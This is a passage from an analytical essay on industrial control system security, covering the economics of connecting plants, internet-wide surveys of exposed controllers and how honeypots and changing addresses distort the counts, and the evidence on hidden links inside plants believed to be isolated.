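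Network attacks make correlated failures easier to cause, because a method that works on one controller works on others of the same model. State officials told The Hacker News (2026) that the Minnesota incidents shared timing and methods of access. Censys reports that federal agencies named one manufacturer's MicroLogix controllers as targets, with incidents in at least seven states. The results so far have been much milder than in the refinery example. Akoto writes that utilities sent staff to run equipment by hand and that officials said the water remained safe. However, a town that can usually borrow a technician from the next town can't do so when both need one at the same time.

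The externality argument applies better to a private company than to a town. If a council owns the water works, most of the people who would have to boil their water are its own residents and voters, so it should care about much more than the $200,000 in its budget. Outsiders may bear a fairly small part of the loss, at least until many towns fail together. But a council has to balance its budget every year, and that budget doesn't include the cost of residents' lost working days. Braham's mayor was talking about keeping basic services affordable, which constrains even a council that cares a great deal.

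A comparison between two industries supports the idea that owners respond to their own losses. Anderson and Fuloria observed that oil and gas companies had stronger risk management than electricity companies, although the United States regulated the electricity companies' control systems and hardly regulated those of oil and gas. They attributed the difference to explosions. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and BP paid $1.6 billion in compensation. BP later became a leading advocate of SCADA security in its industry. A power cut usually only inconveniences customers, and it costs the electricity company much less than it costs them. This is only one comparison, and the industries differ in other ways.

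The US government long assumed that private incentives were mostly enough to protect critical infrastructure. Its 2002 homeland security strategy, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Challenge of Protecting Critical Infrastructure*, relied on the private sector wherever "sufficient incentives exist in the private market to supply protection". The article disagrees, noting that about 85% of the country's critical infrastructure was privately owned. Control Global, a trade publication for control systems specialists, took a similar view in *Cambridge University Security Economics Paper* (2009), a response to Anderson and Fuloria. It agreed that the security of these systems is so important because of the externalities of correlated failure. Anderson and Fuloria had already found electricity companies rearranging their equipment to avoid regulation, the obvious remedy.

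Even an owner who wants to pay for security may not be able to tell whether a product is secure. A town comparing two controllers can check the price and see whether the pump runs, but it can't inspect the code. The maker of the more secure controller then struggles to charge extra for it, and has less reason to make it secure. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where buyers who can't identify a bad car won't pay full price for a good one.

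Anderson and Fuloria were sceptical of independent certification, the usual answer. At the lower levels of one international scheme, commercial laboratories compete for manufacturers' business, so a manufacturer can choose the most lenient one. Researchers found that card terminals used by British banks were badly insecure, although such a laboratory had evaluated them. Anderson and Fuloria preferred the British practice of bringing together security managers from the same industry to compare experiences. These "buyers' clubs" could put more pressure on suppliers than any one utility could. Large energy companies already demanded a lot from suppliers, but a town with two people in public works probably buys what the integrator recommends.

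### Connecting for safety, and connecting safely

Connecting equipment can prevent accidents as well as save money, though the rule so far covers only the savings. An alarm sent to an operator's phone at night can keep a tank from overflowing before morning. WaterWorld's *Xylem’s Flygt automation and control SCADA solution* says that the public works department in Suffolk County ranks alarms by urgency from one central location and acts before some faults develop.

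When it rained, one sewer outfall in Cincinnati used to release about 916 million gallons of untreated wastewater a year. The sewer district installed gates and weirs that adjust automatically, using sensors at the site and further downstream, to hold water back until the system has room for it. EPA reports the district's estimate that this cut the discharge by 557 million gallons a year, or 61%. No publicly known attacker, including the one at Maroochy, has released nearly that much sewage by tampering with controls.

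A fair rule would therefore include the value of prevented accidents in S. In the earlier illustration, if a connection spared the public $35,000 a year in spills and outages, society's threshold would rise from 0.3% to 1%. For some equipment, the safety benefit could close the gap, and a rule that kept every plant offline would then do more harm than the attackers would.

However, Cincinnati's benefit came from linking its sensors and gates to one another, which doesn't require any of them to accept connections from the internet. Most of the other benefits don't require this either. An operator can receive an alarm, and a supplier can repair a fault, without the PLC being exposed. The NCSC recommends that the plant open every connection from its own side, so that it accepts no incoming ones. An outside engineer connects to a gateway in a separate network zone, which checks the engineer's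 identity and relays the session, and the owner switches the access on only when somebody needs it. An intruder would then have to steal a login, break into the gateway or take over an operator's computer. This is considerably harder than scanning for an open modem, although a network path still exists.

In practice, then, most owners are choosing between a cheap connection and a more secure one. Suppose a gateway costs $3,000 a year and reduces p from 1% to 0.1%. The utility with $200,000 at stake would avoid an expected loss of only $1,800, so it wouldn't buy the gateway. It would still connect, because the $15,000 saving is far more than the $2,000 it expects to lose without one. Society would avoid an expected loss of $45,000, far more than the gateway costs. On these figures, the externality leads the utility to connect without enough security, and subsidising the gateway would do more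 good than forbidding the link.

Careful connections also take effort to maintain. Anderson and Fuloria expected security features to make systems harder to use safely, which matters when an operator has to log in during an emergency. They also doubted that a plant's outer boundary would stay closed, because suppliers kept adding new ways in as fast as security engineers could close the old ones.

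## Surveys of control systems exposed on the internet

An outsider can find control systems exposed on the internet by sending a short message to every public address and noting which ones answer as industrial equipment. These scans can find devices that their owners have no record of, such as a cellular modem on a distant well. Researchers have published counts from these scans since 2011. Recent counts range from about 60,000 devices to nearly 20 million, mostly because researchers counted different things. In the past few years, counts of addresses that answer in an industrial protocol have usually been between 100,000 and 180,000 worldwide, and no global series shows a lasting decline.

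### How a scan works

IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for one computer with a fast connection to try them all. Each address has 65,536 numbered ports, which let one machine run several services at once. Each industrial protocol has a customary port, such as 502 for Modbus.

In *An Internet-Wide View of ICS Devices*, Mirian, Ma and colleagues describe scans for five protocols between December 2015 and March 2016. For Modbus, they first tried to connect to every address on port 502, and about 3.5 million accepted the connection. That is weak evidence of Modbus, because any program can use any port. They then sent those addresses a Modbus request for identification, and only about 23,000, or one in 150, replied in Modbus.

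The next step is to classify the device from its reply. About 4,700 of the 23,000 hosts returned a description, usually with a vendor's name and a product code, which the researchers could match to a solar monitor or a water flow meter. The others returned an error message meaning they didn't support the request. A correctly formatted Modbus error is enough to count a device, but it doesn't show what the device controls.

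The last step is to count, and the researcher has to decide whether to count replies, addresses or distinct machines, and over what period. These decisions can change the total more than ten years of new installations would.

Counting every host with the right port open, without sending a second message to check that it uses the protocol, greatly inflates the results. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) found that only one in 2,000 hosts with the right port open was using OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) compared the two methods for 17 protocols and found that searching by port number alone returned about 23 times as many hosts as checking the protocol too.

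Even a proper scan can miss devices, because researchers limit how many requests they send. A Siemens controller that uses the S7 protocol replies only if the request includes suitable identifiers, and six combinations are common. Mirian and colleagues tried two of them, to limit the load on the equipment, and estimated that they reached about 87% of the devices. For DNP3, which electricity and water companies use, they tried only the first 100 possible device numbers at each address, because trying every number would probably have overloaded the hosts. They requested only general information and never changed a setting.

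Many researchers search the records of Shodan or Censys, which scan the internet continuously and let customers query the results, instead of running their own scans. This takes less work, but they miss any devices the service missed. Mirian and colleagues' own scans found 31% to 67% more devices than Shodan on four protocols, but 27% fewer on S7, where they had tried fewer combinations.

### The counts from 2011 to 2026

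In his Cambridge master's dissertation, *Quantitatively Assessing and Visualising Industrial System Attack Surfaces*, Leverett (2011) set out to debunk the "folk myth" that industrial control systems are never connected to the internet. He searched two years of Shodan results for the text that particular products send when a computer contacts them, and identified more than 7,500 devices, including meters, heating systems and SCADA servers. He pointed out that so many were reachable even though many utilities claimed to comply with the North American electricity industry's security standard, which requires a strict electronic perimeter. He warned against drawing global conclusions from the data. The count is enough to disprove the myth, but it is a poor baseline for measuring a trend.

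Project SHINE, which ran from 2012 to 2014, also used Shodan. Infracritical's *Project SHINE (SHodan INtelligence Extraction) Findings Report* (2014) describes a collaboration to collect information on SCADA and control-system devices that appeared to be directly connected to the internet, and to publicize their number. Like Leverett's dissertation, it countered doubts that many such devices existed.

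Mirian and colleagues produced a more reliable baseline because they sent the protocol messages themselves. They found more than 65,000 exposed control systems in 145 countries. Over the three months they watched, the count rose for each of the five protocols, by under 1% for one building-control protocol and by 19% for S7.

Jan Kopriva, who writes for the SANS Institute's online diary, then compared the search services. In May 2021 he found about 74,200 devices on Censys and 80,800 on Shodan, and the numbers appeared to be falling. He reported in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet* (Kopriva, 2024) that the trend had reversed soon after he described it. By April 2024 both services showed about 30,000 more devices, and Modbus accounted for most of the increase. Shodan's count stayed near 100,000 for most of the period, so the rise came early and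 then levelled off.

Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, published a count of about 100,000 exposed control systems in 2023. It then began to report how many different addresses answered each month on 13 protocols. Bitsight's *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT* reports a 12% rise during 2024, from roughly 160,000 to more than 180,000, and forecasts 200,000 for 2025. The count on the same protocols instead peaked in January 2025 and stayed around 170,000 for the rest of the year, according to Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026). Mladenov and colleagues note that Bitsight gave no method for its 2023 figure, so the earlier increase from 100,000 to 160,000 can't be assumed to reflect new equipment.

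Censys counted an average of about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026, roughly 4% more than the approximately 129,000 it counted in 2024. About 70% of them are on consumer and mobile networks. The United States has more than 40,000, or 32% of the world total. Turkey is second, with fewer than 10,000.

| Source | Date of data | What was counted | Origin of the data | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
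| Leverett | Two years to 2011 | Devices matching searches for known products | Shodan | Over 7,500 |
| Mirian and colleagues | March 2016 | Hosts answering in any of 5 protocols | Own scans | Over 65,000 |
| Kopriva | May 2021 | Devices using common industrial protocols | Censys; Shodan | 74,200; 80,800 |
| Kopriva | April 2024 | Devices that each service classes as industrial | Shadowserver; Shodan; Censys | 61,700; 111,100; 237,200 |
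| Kopriva | April 2024 | The Censys devices using any of 6 protocols | Censys | 106,200 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | April 2024 | Hosts answering in any of 17 protocols, on any port | Censys | 139,876 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | 2025 | Devices matching searches for 15 protocols | Shodan | 68,243 |
| Bitsight | 2024 | Different addresses per month, 13 protocols | Own scans | About 160,000, rising to 180,000 |
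| Umbelino | 2025 | Different addresses per month, 13 protocols | Bitsight's scans | About 170,000 |
| Censys | 2024; early 2026 | Hosts running control-system services and tools | Own scans | 129,000; 134,000 |

Shadowserver, which supplied the lowest of Kopriva's 2024 figures, is a non-profit that scans the internet and reports security problems.

The last column is not a reliable guide to the trend, because nearly every row uses its own definition. A fairer comparison is between Mirian and colleagues' data for the five protocols they scanned and Mladenov and colleagues' data for the same five, excluding hosts that the latter suspected were honeypots (decoys built to look like real devices and attract attackers).

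| Protocol | Typical use | March 2016 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Industrial equipment of many kinds | 23,120 | 49,040 |
| Siemens S7 | Manufacturing | 2,798 | 8,792 |
| DNP3 | Electricity and water | 429 | 585 |
| Niagara Fox | Buildings | 26,535 | 20,646 |
| BACnet | Buildings | 16,813 | 11,449 |
| Total | | 69,695 | 90,512 |

On this comparison, exposure grew by about 30% in eight years. The two building protocols together fell by about a quarter, while the other three more than doubled. Some of the growth is an artefact, since the later data covers every port and the 2016 scans covered only the usual ones. Part of the Modbus increase may also be solar equipment, which already made up 16% of the Modbus devices that Mirian and colleagues could identify. Even so, there is little sign here that the warnings of the 1990s and 2000s, or Stuxnet, led owners to take industrial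 controllers off the internet faster than others put them on.

### Why the totals differ

In late April 2024, Kopriva and Mladenov's group both used Censys data, a week apart, to count control systems exposed on the internet. Kopriva counted 237,200 when he included everything Censys labelled as industrial, and 106,200 when he included only systems using one of six common protocols. Mladenov and colleagues counted 139,876 using 17 protocols. Censys now gives about 129,000 for that year. The equipment on the internet is unlikely to have changed much in a week, so the choice of what to include as a control system changed the count by a factor of more than two.

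Kopriva thought the largest figure was inflated because the label covered devices that use no industrial protocol. Some of these arguably belong in the count, though. An HMI with an ordinary web page has labeled buttons, so it may give a stranger more control than a bare PLC would. Umbelino notes that newer controllers often have a built-in web server and file server as well as Modbus. Counting only devices that respond to industrial protocols would miss a controller that exposed only its web page, but a broader count may include unrelated devices such as printers.

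The total also depends on which protocols a survey includes. When Umbelino added two protocols to Bitsight's list of 13, the 2025 figure rose from about 170,000 to about 180,000. The two count equally towards the total, although one, IEC 104, is used to operate substations and circuit breakers, and the other belongs to a program that manages backup batteries for computers.

Building controls make up a large part of many counts. Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* (2024) reports more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, but only 18,000 after excluding known building-control protocols. The smaller number is more useful to a reader worried about water and power, but it leaves out decisions that matter for a broader base rate. An owner who exposes heating, lifts or door locks has made much the same choice as one who exposes a pump.

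Services also differ in what they can detect. Kopriva found 54,770 Modbus devices in Censys, 33,036 in Shodan and about 6,300 in Shadowserver. Modbus accounts for most of the difference between Shadowserver's total and the other two. Rodda and Mavroudis used Shodan, where a researcher often has to search by a protocol's usual port or by a characteristic phrase in the reply, so devices on unusual ports are easy to miss. That may be why their count is half the one Mladenov's group obtained from Censys.

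Counts of British control systems online range from about 1,500 to 3,200, depending on what is counted and how. Censys found about 1,500 through 18 automation protocols, plus roughly 1,700 web pages for administering equipment, over 80% of which seemed to belong to building controls. Including those pages brings the total to about 3,200. Umbelino gives 2,600, counting each combination of address and protocol separately, so a device that answers in two protocols counts twice.

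#### Changing addresses

Many home and mobile internet providers periodically change a customer's IP address, so one pump can appear under several addresses in a year. Of the apparently real devices that Mladenov and colleagues found in January 2024, only 68% were at the same addresses in late April. About 34,000 addresses had dropped out and 45,000 new ones had appeared, but the number in each network had barely changed, which suggests that most of the new addresses belonged to the same machines.

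At that pace, adding up every address seen over a year would give roughly 260,000, more than twice the number online at any one time. For this reason, Umbelino switched from yearly totals to monthly averages when comparing countries. A monthly count still includes some machines twice.

Identifying individual machines is a better method than counting addresses. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019), in *Industrial Control Systems*, did this using serial numbers and similar details in replies that Shodan had collected over three weeks of December 2018. For EtherNet/IP, a protocol common in factories, they began with 111,873 replies and discarded 87,786 as bad data. The remaining 24,087 came from 9,040 distinct machines, or 8,970 after excluding 70 that they judged to be honeypots. For S7, the same procedure reduced 35,821 replies to 1,957 devices. The method works only for protocols in which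 devices reveal enough identifying details, which is probably why the large surveys still count addresses.

#### The 20 million figure

Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) summarises research with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, and gives a total more than 80 times as large as any of the others. It reports nearly 20 million OT-related devices directly online in 2024, up from 6 million in 2023, based on more than 110 million observations. (It calls this a 332% surge. Going from 6 million to 20 million is a rise of about 233%, so 332% is probably the ratio between the two years.)

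Changing addresses can explain a small part of this. Palo Alto Networks scans several times a day and its figure covers a year, so it would record many addresses that a monthly snapshot misses. But the turnover that Mladenov and colleagues measured would only double or triple a count of 140,000. Also counting every host with a suitable port open would multiply the result by 23, to about 6 to 10 million. That is still well short of 20 million, and the company says it fingerprinted the devices instead of counting open ports.

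Most of the gap therefore probably comes from a much broader definition of "OT-related", which may include web pages, remote-access gateways and other services around the equipment. The growth rate also suggests this, since Bitsight, using a fixed set of protocols, found a rise of 12% during the year in which this figure more than tripled. If the increase consisted of controllers, everyone else's scans would have had to miss about 14 million new or newly connected ones. The number may be useful to a company that wants to find every stray service on its own network, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many pumps, breakers and boilers are exposed.

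### Correcting for honeypots

Researchers and security companies run honeypots to learn how attackers behave, and a good honeypot answers a scan just as a controller would. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a census of roughly 150,000 exposed systems for the estimate that about one in five apparent devices is a honeypot or some other anomaly. The census matches the work of Mladenov and colleagues, who suspected 15% of hosts in April 2024 and about 25% in January 2025. One in five is roughly the midpoint of those two figures.

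They used several clues to judge whether a host was a honeypot. Some honeypot software comes with default details that owners forget to change. The popular program Conpot, for example, uses the plant name "Mouser Factory", so they labelled any host with that name a honeypot with high confidence. They gave a medium-confidence label to hosts in commercial data centres such as Amazon's cloud, where real controllers are rarely kept, and to hosts with more than 30 open ports, since real controllers seldom run more than a few services. Weaker signs, such as a university network or more than ten open ports, counted as medium confidence in combination and low confidence alone.

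The researchers tested these rules on two of their own honeypots and correctly identified both. They also wrote to some network owners. A large energy company in Northern Europe confirmed that a device they had classed as real was real and exposed by accident, and a Dutch research network confirmed that four suspected honeypots were the work of security researchers. These checks are encouraging but very few. About a third of the suspected honeypots in April 2024 had only the low-confidence label.

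Applying the correction to the Censys count for early 2026 gives

134,000 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 107,000

with a range from about 100,000 at 25% to 114,000 at 15%. Censys is the right count to use because Mladenov's group worked from Censys data. Umbelino already removes known honeypots from Bitsight's figures, so taking another fifth off those would correct twice. The same danger exists to a lesser degree here, since Censys attaches its own warning labels to suspicious hosts. Those labels covered 69% of the honeypots that the researchers identified. If Censys had dropped every labelled host before counting, the corrected figure would be closer to 124,000.

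Correcting for honeypots matters even more for the trend. The suspected honeypot share rose by ten percentage points between the two snapshots, or about 13,000 hosts on a base of 134,000. Censys reports a total increase of only 5,000 hosts between 2024 and 2026, so real exposure could have fallen slightly while the published total rose. Mladenov and colleagues say that the number of real devices rose over their year of snapshots, but their rounded totals (140,000 hosts with 15% honeypots, then 150,000 with 25%) would imply a small drop. At most, these figures support the claim that real exposure has been roughly flat since 2024.

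The share of suspected honeypots also varies widely by protocol. In April 2024 it was about 8% for Modbus, 48% for DNP3 and 92% for ProConOS, a rarely seen controller protocol. About half of the DNP3 equipment reported as exposed could therefore be decoys. The share also varies by country, and Turkey had very few honeypots among its nearly 10,000 hosts.

Other methods of detecting honeypots give different results. *Time-to-Lie* (Williams, Edwards and Gardiner, 2024) estimated the starting value of a counter that every internet packet carries and each router reduces by one. Siemens controllers start the counter at 30, 60 or 255, Linux computers at 64 and Windows computers at 128, so a "Siemens controller" that starts at 64 may be a program running on Linux. The test's results differed from Shodan's honeypot labels on nearly 2,000 of the roughly 5,100 hosts compared.

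In most of the disagreements, the packet test suggested a honeypot and Shodan did not. The researchers inspected 629 of these hosts by hand and found few other signs of a decoy, though some were on mobile networks. There, a cellular modem running Linux may have answered the test in place of a real controller behind it. If so, the packet test would overestimate honeypots on mobile networks, where much of the real equipment is. Still, the two methods disagreed on two hosts in five, which is a good reason to treat the 20% as a rough adjustment.

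### What the counts leave out

Scans miss some exposed equipment. Censys and most other known scanners honor opt-out requests from network owners, and Mladenov and colleagues left out IPv6, the newer address system, because data on it was scarce. One address can also hide several machines. They found 388 apparently real controllers that shared an address with an email server, and the few they looked into were at industrial plants, where a single router evidently served the whole site.

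Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch (2019), in *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core*, monitored traffic for six months at an internet exchange in Europe and on a link between Japan and the United States. After they filtered out scanner traffic, some of the remaining unencrypted industrial messages belonged to real installations that recent scan projects had not detected. A firewall can block outsiders from connecting to a controller, which keeps it out of scan-based surveys, while the controller's own messages still cross the internet in a form that others can read or alter. Such a controller has a network path even though it is not exposed in the sense used here.

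#### The total number of controllers

The most serious omission for a base rate is the total number of devices, exposed or not. If all 107,000 devices in the corrected Censys count are real, they would make up about 11% of one million comparable devices worldwide, or about 0.2% of 50 million. Both totals are invented, because nobody has a good estimate. Umbelino calls the total challenging to obtain and observes that even a single organisation rarely finishes an inventory of its own devices.

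As a substitute, he divided each country's exposed devices by its industrial energy use. Portugal has 1,100 exposures and Britain has 2,600, but on his figures British industry uses more than nine times as much energy. Portugal therefore has about four times as many exposures per unit of energy. The United States, which leads every raw count, drops towards the bottom of the ranking. He describes the measure as coarse. An aluminium smelter uses a great deal of power with few controllers, while a town full of small workshops uses little power with many. The measure can help compare countries, but it can't be used to calculate the share of owners who exposed something.

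Without a count of all the controllers that could use the five protocols, it is unclear whether the exposed share rose or fell. The number of exposed devices on those protocols rose by 30% between 2016 and 2024, but the total number of such controllers quite possibly grew faster. If so, the exposed share fell, and owners may have become more careful even though more devices are exposed.

The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, and Censys found 18,000 exposed American devices outside building control. If every device belonged to a different drinking water system, about 12% of the systems would have one, which is a rough ceiling. Many of the devices must be in factories, solar farms and sewage works, so the true share is probably much lower, even allowing for equipment that the scan missed. It is very likely that only a minority of American water utilities have devices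 directly exposed to the internet. These scans don't detect indirect network paths, so they can't be used to set a similar ceiling for those.

#### Whether a device accepts commands

A reply to a scan shows that a device is reachable, which for older protocols is nearly the same as write access. A reachable Modbus controller, for example, will often accept commands from any sender. Even then, a given memory location may be read-only, or the device may be a meter that controls nothing. Responsible researchers don't test for write access, because that would mean changing a setting on someone else's machinery.

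OPC UA, a newer protocol, lets an owner require a login. Over seven months in 2020, Dahlmanns and colleagues found between 1,761 and 2,069 hosts that used it. In the last scan, 42% of the hosts only listed the addresses of other servers. Of the 1,114 full servers, 92% had some security fault, but only 24% lacked access control. Many of the faults were weaknesses such as outdated encryption, so the 92% figure doesn't mean that strangers could operate nearly all of the servers.

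Limited evidence suggests that human-machine interfaces (HMIs) exposed on the internet often allow write access. Censys reported in 2024 that anyone could operate nearly half of the exposed American HMIs it linked to water and wastewater without logging in. It identified these HMIs from details on their screens, such as a town's name, so the sample may overrepresent careless owners.

#### How important it is

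The surveys count every device equally, whether it controls a chlorine pump or cinema lighting. Mirian and colleagues found 40 cinema controllers among the Niagara Fox devices, along with equipment at airports and water treatment plants. Most replies had too little detail to show where the device was installed. But AT&T's address records named some business subscribers, which let the researchers trace 15 Modbus devices to medical and blood donation centres and nine to energy companies.

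One of the energy companies was Pacific Gas and Electric, which had supplied a member of the 1997 commission that warned about such connections. The researchers noticed that devices belonging to well-known power companies tended to be outside the companies' main networks, where an ordinary audit would miss them. A company can evidently know about the risk and employ people to manage it, yet still have a controller on another company's phone network without their knowledge.

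In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 exposed devices over four years. They noted that the large-scale attacks predicted for nearly a decade had not arrived, although the number of vulnerable devices kept growing. The attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 make that observation look dated. But for most of the period these surveys cover, an owner with an exposed controller could have gone several years without an incident, and so would have had little evidence of their own that connecting it was a mistake.

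## Connections inside plants believed to be isolated

An internet scan finds a controller only if the controller itself responds. Many others have an indirect connection, a network path through at least one other computer, that their owners often don't know about. The best-known evidence comes from a former US homeland security official, who said he had assessed more than 500 systems whose owners told him there was no connection, and had found one every time. His account is good evidence that owners' assurances are unreliable, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all plants are connected.

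### How indirect connections arise

Managers at a water works want yesterday's flow readings on their office computers. A common solution is a server that collects readings from the control network and answers queries from the office. Both networks can address this server, although the office computers can't address a PLC directly. An intruder who takes over an office computer and then the server can send commands to the control equipment, which already accepts connections from the server. A shared printer can create the same problem, because it is a small computer that accepts jobs from both networks.

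Shared accounts can undermine a firewall even when it works as intended. If the office and the plant use the same logins, someone who steals an engineer's office password may be able to log in to a control workstation as that engineer. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that such compromises tied with ransomware as the most frequently cited type of incident in the SANS Institute's latest survey, at 31%. Intruders may not need to reach a PLC. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes attackers in 2025 who targeted login systems and the servers hosting operators' software, which left operators unable to see or control the process.

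Suppliers usually connect through a virtual private network (VPN) to a "jump host", a computer inside the plant that their engineers use to reach the controllers. The jump host is a safeguard because it gives the owner one place to check logins. But the connection starts on the supplier's computers, which the owner can't inspect, and the same supplier may have links to dozens of other plants.

An engineer's laptop can connect two networks that no cable joins. If the engineer downloads a program update at the office and later plugs the laptop into a programmable logic controller, any malware the laptop picked up at the office can reach the controller. A wiring diagram of the plant won't show this route. An AI agent running on the laptop under the engineer's account would have the same access as the engineer.

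Neither a scan nor the firewall's logs will reveal old telephone modems, because they have no internet address and their calls don't pass through the firewall. People also bring in unplanned devices. Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* lists game consoles and connected cars among those found at 30,000 critical infrastructure sites. Consumer devices were at most about 0.2% of the 45 million devices the company examined, and some were on hospital and commercial networks.

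### What McGurk said

The official was Seán McGurk, who directed the Department of Homeland Security's centre for responding to cyber incidents. He made the claim under oath in May 2011, at a hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011). Some years later, while working for a network security company, he repeated it on a conference panel covered in FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk*. The two versions differ in several ways.

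| | Testimony, May 2011 | Conference panel, after 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | "Hundreds" | "Over 500" |
| Where | Private sector | Critical infrastructure worldwide |
| What owners had told him | Not mentioned | In every case, that there was no connection |
| What he found | No control network separate from the office network | The owners were never right |
| Direct connections | 11 on average, up to 250 | About 11 on average |

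The later version is also easy to misread. FedScoop quotes McGurk as saying that owners denied any connectivity "between the IT and the [Internet]". The reporter supplied the bracketed word, and it is probably wrong. Few companies would claim that their office computers were offline, and McGurk went on to count links between the control network and the office network. His testimony doesn't mention the internet in this connection either. The claim is therefore about links to office networks and doesn't show that every plant is on the internet.

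It is also hard to believe that all 500 owners denied having a link, because large utilities had built such links on purpose and some of the people McGurk spoke to must have known. He was more likely summarising many similar conversations, which would still be striking.

The average of 11 connections may be far from the number at most plants. If 24 plants had one connection each and a twenty-fifth had 250, the average would be about 11. McGurk gave no median, so the typical plant could have had two or three.

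### What zero in 500 would mean

Suppose that the 500 assessments were a random sample of all plants, and that a share p of plants is truly isolated. The chance of finding no isolated plant in 500 tries is

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

If 0.6% of plants were isolated, the chance of finding none in 500 would be about 5%, and it would be lower if more were isolated. Statisticians therefore call 0.6% the 95% upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3 ÷ n after zero cases in n tries, which here is 3 ÷ 500.

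The bound depends on the figure of 500, which appears only in the panel remark. If the "hundreds" in the testimony meant 200, the bound would be 1.5%. McGurk also told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that his department had carried out 75 risk assessments over the past year, and using 75 would make the bound 4%. At that pace, 500 assessments would take nearly seven years, so that figure is plausible if he included work by his teams or work he did after leaving the government.

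A larger problem is that the sample wasn't random. McGurk testified that the assessments were voluntary, and that his teams also visited companies that reported intrusions. A plant with no outside links has much less reason to ask for help with network security. Suppose, for illustration, that connected plants were ten times as likely as isolated ones to have an assessment. The upper bound on the isolated share of all plants would then rise from 0.6% to 5.7%. If connected plants were a hundred times as likely to have one, the bound would be about 38%.

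McGurk's results could also understate the share of all plants that were connected. If nearly every owner sincerely believed that the plant was isolated, the sample left out the owners who knew about their links. Nobody can tell which bias was larger, because he published no list of sites. He also didn't define a connection, so his teams may have counted a carefully guarded link, or one that only let data out, the same way as a forgotten cable. And several assessments may have covered plants with the same owner or contractor, in which case the 500 assessments carry less information than 500 independent ones.

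Even a perfect sample would have measured something less serious than exposure, because an intruder has to break into the office network before using a link from it. The calculation sets no limit on how many plants make it hard to break into that network.

### The yearly surveys

Dragos, an industrial security company, and the SANS Institute each publish annual figures that bear on outside connections. Dragos reports on its work for customers, and SANS surveys people who work in industrial security. Neither gives the share of all plants with an outside link, and the questions change too much from year to year for the figures to show a trend.

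| Source | Year of data | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos | 2019 | Incident cases, number not given | Intruder came directly from the internet in 100% |
| Dragos | 2025 | Incident cases, number not given | Intruder exploited a VPN or jump host, or reused a login for one, in 73% |
| Dragos | 2025 | Customer engagements, number not given | Problems with remote access in 50% |
| SANS | 2025 | 330 respondents | 22% had an incident; half of incidents involved unauthorised outside access |
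| SANS | 2026 | 696 respondents | 34% had an incident |

The 100% figure comes from *DISC*, a set of conference slides (Lee, 2020), and the 2025 figures come from a Dragos briefing (2026). These cases are useful for learning how intruders get in, but they can't include an isolated plant that nobody managed to enter, because companies call in Dragos after an intrusion. The change from 100% to 73% doesn't mean that plants became better isolated, since a VPN is usually reachable from the internet too.

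The briefing describes one group that exploited flaws in a popular VPN product within 48 hours of their disclosure, then handed its access to a second group that specialises in infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* adds that remote-access equipment often sits so close to production networks that an intruder meets little further resistance.

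*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) gives the fullest account of the SANS results. The finding that half of incidents involved outside access rests on only about 73 organisations (22% of 330 respondents), half of which is about 36. The newest edition has a larger sample. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, and Muncaster report its findings on incidents and recovery but do not give the share of plants with outside connections.

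The security company Forescout analysed network segments, the sections into which an organisation divides its network. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that few segments with industrial equipment were separate from everything else. *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese summary, gives the sample as 47,700 segments at 209 organisations and describes the 13% more exactly, as segments containing only industrial equipment. The other 87% also held devices such as cameras or payment terminals. "Fully isolated" is therefore too strong, because a segment containing only industrial equipment can still have a route to the office network. The study suggests that keeping industrial equipment on its own segment is uncommon, at least among the organisations Forescout examined, but it doesn't measure air gaps.

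The surveys agree best with McGurk on how little owners know about their own networks. Christopher found that 31% of respondents had either no formal central list of their remote access points or no list at all. Lee reported that network diagrams were missing or wrong in 51% of Dragos's 2019 cases. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 68% of infrastructure leaders could not see every connected device. Owners who lack this information may sincerely but mistakenly say that their plants are isolated.

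Some of the unlisted links probably date from the pandemic. Christopher (2025) writes in *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* that many improvised remote-access arrangements from 2020 were never replaced with properly designed ones, but he gives no count. At most 13% of respondents had fully introduced session recording or live approval of remote sessions.

An owner who doesn't know which computers can reach the controllers also can't reliably keep an AI agent away from them. Dragos warns that companies are deploying AI in plants before they can monitor what happens there, so after a fault they may be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack, an AI error or an authorised change.

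### Plants that do stay separate

Some owners have isolated equipment and checked that it stayed isolated. The Bureau of Reclamation regularly tested whether its dam controls were isolated, and American nuclear plants are legally required to isolate their critical systems. The bureau's evidence, like McGurk's, is one official's statement. The bureau's official allowed for rare links to the office network, so a strict assessor might have counted some of its sites as connected.

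It may be better to count connected actuators than connected plants, because owners can isolate the few actuators that could do the most harm and connect the rest. The bureau, for example, never connected its spillway gates to SCADA. McGurk's method would still count such a dam as connected if its control system had one link to an office, even though no message from outside could open the spillway.

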